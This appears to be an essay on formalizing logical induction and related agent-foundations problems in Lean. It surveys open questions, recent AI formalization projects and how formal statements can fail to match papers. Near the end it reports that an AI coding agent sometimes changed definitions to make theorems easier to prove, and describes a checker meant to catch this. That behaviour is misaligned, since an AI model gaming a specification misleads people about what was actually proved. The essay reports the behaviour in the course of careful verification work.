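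| Needs a parameter | How much slower than its traders must a market be? | A market that takes g(n) steps on day n can resist all traders that take t(n) steps. | Formulas for g and t |
| Needs a parameter | Which theories allow a fast logical inductor? | Theory X has a polynomial-time logical inductor. | The theory, and how fast the process issues its theorems |
| Needs a parameter | Can a logical inductor be turned into a boundedly rational inductive agent? | An agent that uses the inductor's estimates and explores on a fixed schedule meets both conditions. | The schedule and the class of hypotheses |
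| Needs a parameter | Does an agent trust itself through long detours? | The gain it expects from letting another program choose for c(n) days is at most zero in the limit. | How fast c grows and how fast the estimates converge |
| Needs a definition | What is a good answer to a counterpossible? | None | A rule for the right answer |
| Needs a definition | When should a reasoner stop calculating and act? | None | What counts as a good use of limited computing time |
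| Needs a definition | Would an agent keep its decision rule in its successors? | Several, for different decision rules | An agreed rule, and a successor with its own inductor |

The weaker criterion counts a trader's profit only if it is guaranteed in every plausible world. The counterexample given earlier uses a deductive process that never issues anything, but the claim also fails when restricted to processes for Peano arithmetic, if the method may be uncomputable. The counterexample for this case fixes one such process and assigns truth values to the atoms in order. If the theory and the earlier choices settle an atom, it gets that value, and otherwise a fair coin toss decides. The price of each sentence is its probability of coming out true. The method keeps these prices as long as the process it is given issues what the fixed one would, and switches to LIA's construction if the two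 ever differ.

At these constant prices a trader's average net worth is zero, so there is always a plausible world in which it has gained nothing. The method thus prevents guaranteed profits on every consistent process. But it fails the original criterion on the chosen process, provided the forum proof about constant prices can be repaired. The forum commenter who reported Eisenstat's result recalled that it also covers uncomputable methods, so the unpublished proof must use a different definition or a further assumption.

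### Choosing the parameters

Levine's September 2026 invitation to mathematicians lists eight open problems, chosen to be accessible to a working mathematician with no experience of AI safety. None is about logical inductors. The closest is about Löb's theorem when proofs have limited length. Given a proof of "if P is provable, then P" that is k symbols long, how many symbols might the shortest proof of P need?

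Levine's question becomes precise once someone fixes a proof system and a way of coding formulas as numbers. Levine suggests looking for a polynomial bound with explicit constants, starting with the smaller task of tabulating the shortest proof length at which two particular programs cooperate.

The question about market speed could take the same form: for traders that run in t(n) steps, determine the smallest g(n) that is enough for the market. A proof assistant needs a definite claim to prove, so somebody has to propose a formula for g first. A sensible first case would be a theory where both answers are easy to compute for small n.

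### From prose to a statement: the speed limit

"No program computes the prices of a logical inductor in polynomial time" is already close to a formal statement. In the Lean-like notation used earlier, it might become:

```
theorem no_fast_inductor (D : Process) (P : Prices)
    (h1 : D issues all theorems of Peano arithmetic and nothing else)
    (h2 : Peano arithmetic is consistent)
    (h3 : Criterion {T | PolyTime T} P D) :
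  ¬ ∃ Q, (Q runs in polynomial time) ∧ ∀ n φ, Q n φ = P n φ
```

The prose leaves unspecified what Q's running time should be polynomial in. If it is polynomial in the day number n alone, Q has no time to read a very long sentence φ, and the theorem is trivially true. The time limit should therefore depend on n plus the length of φ. Q could also be required to write out the whole price list for the day, but this stronger requirement would make the theorem weaker.

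The hypotheses need similar care. Without `h2`, the statement would be false if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, because every market, including fast ones, would then meet the criterion. It would be false for the same reason if `h3` allowed a class containing only a trader that never trades. A prover might expose these mistakes by failing to prove the statement or by proving its negation, but it would not show that the statement is weaker than it could be. The paper argument also rules out a fast program that is always within 49 cents of the right price, and a person has to decide whether to ask the prover for that stronger result.

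This theorem would make a good early target because its proof doesn't use LIA or Brouwer's theorem. The proof assumes that a fast program Q exists and derives a contradiction, so Q is the program that the self-referring sentences describe. Machine-checking it would mean formalizing provability induction, the diagonal lemma, and the proof that two lists built with Q are efficient.

### From prose to a statement: what would have happened

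The five-and-ten problem raises the question of what the agent's utility would have been if it had taken 10. An obvious formal version is that, for every logical inductor, the expected utility given "the agent takes 10" tends to 1. This statement is well-formed but false, as Garrabrant's example of the rich trader shows. A prover could be given that refutation to check today, on the same terms as the other ready questions.

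A positive result needs a rule that gives the right answer in every game, not just this one:

```
def GoodAnswers (P : Prices) (right : Game → Action → Rat) : Prop :=
  ∀ G a, the expected utility in G on day n, given action a,
         tends to  right G a
```

The difficulty is in `right`. One might define it by running the game's program with the agent's action replaced by a. Andrew Critch's draft *Abstract open problems in AI alignment* (2016) has a game for which this is ambiguous. The game is a version of Newcomb's problem written as a program:

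1. It searches all strings of up to k symbols for a proof that the agent outputs 1. If it finds one, it sets A to 1,000,000, and otherwise to 0.
2. It runs the agent. Output 1 earns A points, and output 2 earns A + 1,000.

An agent that thinks it controls only the second step treats A as fixed, outputs 2 and earns 1,000. An agent that thinks it controls both steps outputs 1 and, if k is large enough, earns 1,000,000. So `right` could replace only the agent's action in step 2, or also what the proof search finds in step 1. Lean would accept either definition, and a prover could prove theorems about either one.

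Critch prefers the version with the larger payoff here, but has no general rule for which quantities an agent controls. Suppose the game runs a copy of the agent's code with an added comment that doesn't affect the output. The agent presumably controls that copy too, but it is hard to say how different a copy must be before the agent no longer controls it. Critch suspects that control comes in degrees.

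The same draft asks how to manage beliefs and decisions with exactly 1 GB of memory, a 1 GHz processor and 1 TB of disk space. People must be able to prove theorems about the procedure, and it may not use a larger computer to find the best program for the small one. The question is not yet a theorem statement, because it specifies the hardware but not what the procedure should guarantee.

### What AI provers had done by late 2026

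AI systems have formalized much longer proofs than those in *Logical Induction*. In early September 2026 Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the code is public in its *fermats-last-theorem* repository. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, the proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Anthropic says the work took 11 days with only occasional high-level guidance from people, though earlier attempts supplied about 7% of the final lines. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by a mathematician who had been formalizing a more modern proof, the AI followed an exposition from 1995.

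Lean has checked this proof, but the 11 days and the limited human role are the company's own claims. The result shows that an AI system can write a very long formal proof when the mathematics is already written down. It is weaker evidence about a theory with new definitions. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only whole numbers and powers, so a reader can tell what Lean has proved without reading any of the 13 million lines. To trust a theorem about logical inductors, the reader also has to check what the formal versions of "exploit" and "polynomial time" mean.

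Two other projects are more similar because they had to formalize many definitions. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) describe how 30,000 AI agents took a week to formalize a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics of more than 500 pages. The result has 130,000 lines and 5,900 declarations. They estimate that the computing cost no more than the salaries of a team of experts who could do the same job.

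Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, converted 20 whole research papers on mathematical optimization, with these results:

- **Size.** After corrections by hand, the 20 papers came to 110,910 lines of Lean for 411 pages.
- **Cost.** Writing the statements and proofs took about 2.2 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The cheapest paper needed 11 million and the most expensive 275 million.
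- **Human share.** Four experts compared the Lean statements with the papers, with two experts checking each paper, and repaired what was wrong.

Both projects produced around 260 or 270 lines per page. At that rate, the nine-page construction of LIA would take about 2,400 lines and the appendices of *Logical Induction* about 13,000, roughly an eighth of what the Stacks Project figures suggested. These estimates are probably too low, because Bai and colleagues first had an AI system formalize part of a textbook to supply the background theory, and a logical induction project would need similar groundwork on running times. Rates also vary widely. *EconCSLib* (2026), a collection of papers on economics and computation, had reached 986,391 lines for 24 papers by July 2026, with four of them only partly formalized.

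### When the proof is right and the statement is wrong

All 20 of the projects that Bai and colleagues generated compiled with no gaps in their proofs, but the experts found that 21 of the 494 formal items did not match the paper. An AI checker had approved one of these, a Lean version of the paper's claim that the path of a certain system converges if a particular condition holds. The Lean theorem assumed the condition and concluded the same condition, without mentioning the path, so its proof was a single word.

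An error rate of about 4% would be more serious for logical induction, because almost every theorem depends on the same few definitions. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports an error of this sort in an early draft. The AI system wrote the rule for proving "for all x" without the textbook's side conditions. One of them forbids assuming something about a particular y and then concluding that it holds for everything. Without that condition, one can assume y = 0, derive "every number is 0", and so prove "if y = 0, then every number is 0". Substituting 0 for y makes the "if" part true, which proves that every number is 0.

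Lean accepts a definition like this because it is a legitimate definition of a bad logic. If someone used it for the deductive process, the process would be inconsistent and every market would be a logical inductor, but the proofs would still compile.

Lean has checked the proofs in *EconCSLib*, and an AI judge has approved the translations. As of July 2026, people had not finished comparing the formal statements with the papers, so the claim that the library proves the papers' theorems depends on the AI judge's approval.

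*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes Theo, a system that formalized the main theorems of seven research papers and took results cited from earlier work as explicit axioms. A logical induction project could likewise start by taking Brouwer's theorem as an axiom, since proof assistants have already checked other proofs of it. Taking provability induction as an axiom to reach the results about self-trust sooner would be riskier, because any mistake in its paper proof would then go unnoticed.

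The example nearest to logical induction is the work on programs that read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* settles an open problem about what happens when DupocBot, which defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates, meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Lean's kernel has checked the answer. For the match-ups that remain open, the paper proves what the outcome depends on. The same approach would suit the questions above that need a parameter, since a prover can establish that if the estimates converge at a given rate, then the agent trusts itself for a given time, before anyone knows the actual rate.

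### Is the theory worth formalizing?

Checking known theorems can expose errors. In July 2026 Levine asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to audit about 200 pages of open problems that another AI model had written overnight. While checking one of the problems, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and a version of the theorem now has a Lean proof. Since an audit exposed the gap, this example supports careful checking in general more than formalization in particular.

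Several results about agents that use logical inductors would benefit from such checking. The original paper on asymptotic decision theory contained a false theorem, Eisenstat's result about detours has a step with only a rough justification, and one extension of the tiling theorems appears only in a self-published manuscript. People checking these results could build on formal proofs of the 2016 theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London quoted by TechRadar, takes the Fermat proof as a sign that AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on.

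Writing a formal statement can also help before anyone has a proof. According to *Scaling the mathematics open problem benchmark*, one goal of Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, launched in 2025, is to clarify the precise meaning of conjectures. Its listing, *Formal Conjectures*, invites people to correct inaccurate formalizations. The ready questions about inductors would fit a collection like this, though each would need a page of definitions.

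The argument against using a machine prover now is that the hard questions need definitions more than proofs. The best statement of this argument is in Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal by a mathematician who names logical induction as one possible subject. The applicant admits that theoretical AI safety is mostly held back by a lack of good definitions and conjectures, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. Proving every theorem in *Logical Induction* in Lean would not settle how to define `right`.

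Formalization probably helps a little with definitions too, because a precise proposal is easier to refute. But people found the rich trader and the counterexample to sharp self-trust without a proof assistant, and the difficult part was thinking of them. The case for formalizing the results about successors is stronger, because their definitions are at least written down and the doubt is about whether the proofs work.

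The proposal also divides the work sensibly. A person would write the definitions and theorem statements, and small lemmas to test them, while AI systems would write most of the proofs. The applicant had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, so a separate program called Comparator would check that each finished proof matches the statement the person wrote.

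This works best when statements are short and proofs are long. Logical induction fits well because its definitions take about a page (apart from polynomial time) and its proofs take some sixty pages. The applicant asked for at least $7,000 for two months, or up to $30,000 for six, to cover logical induction and several other subjects. Manifund lists no bids on the project.
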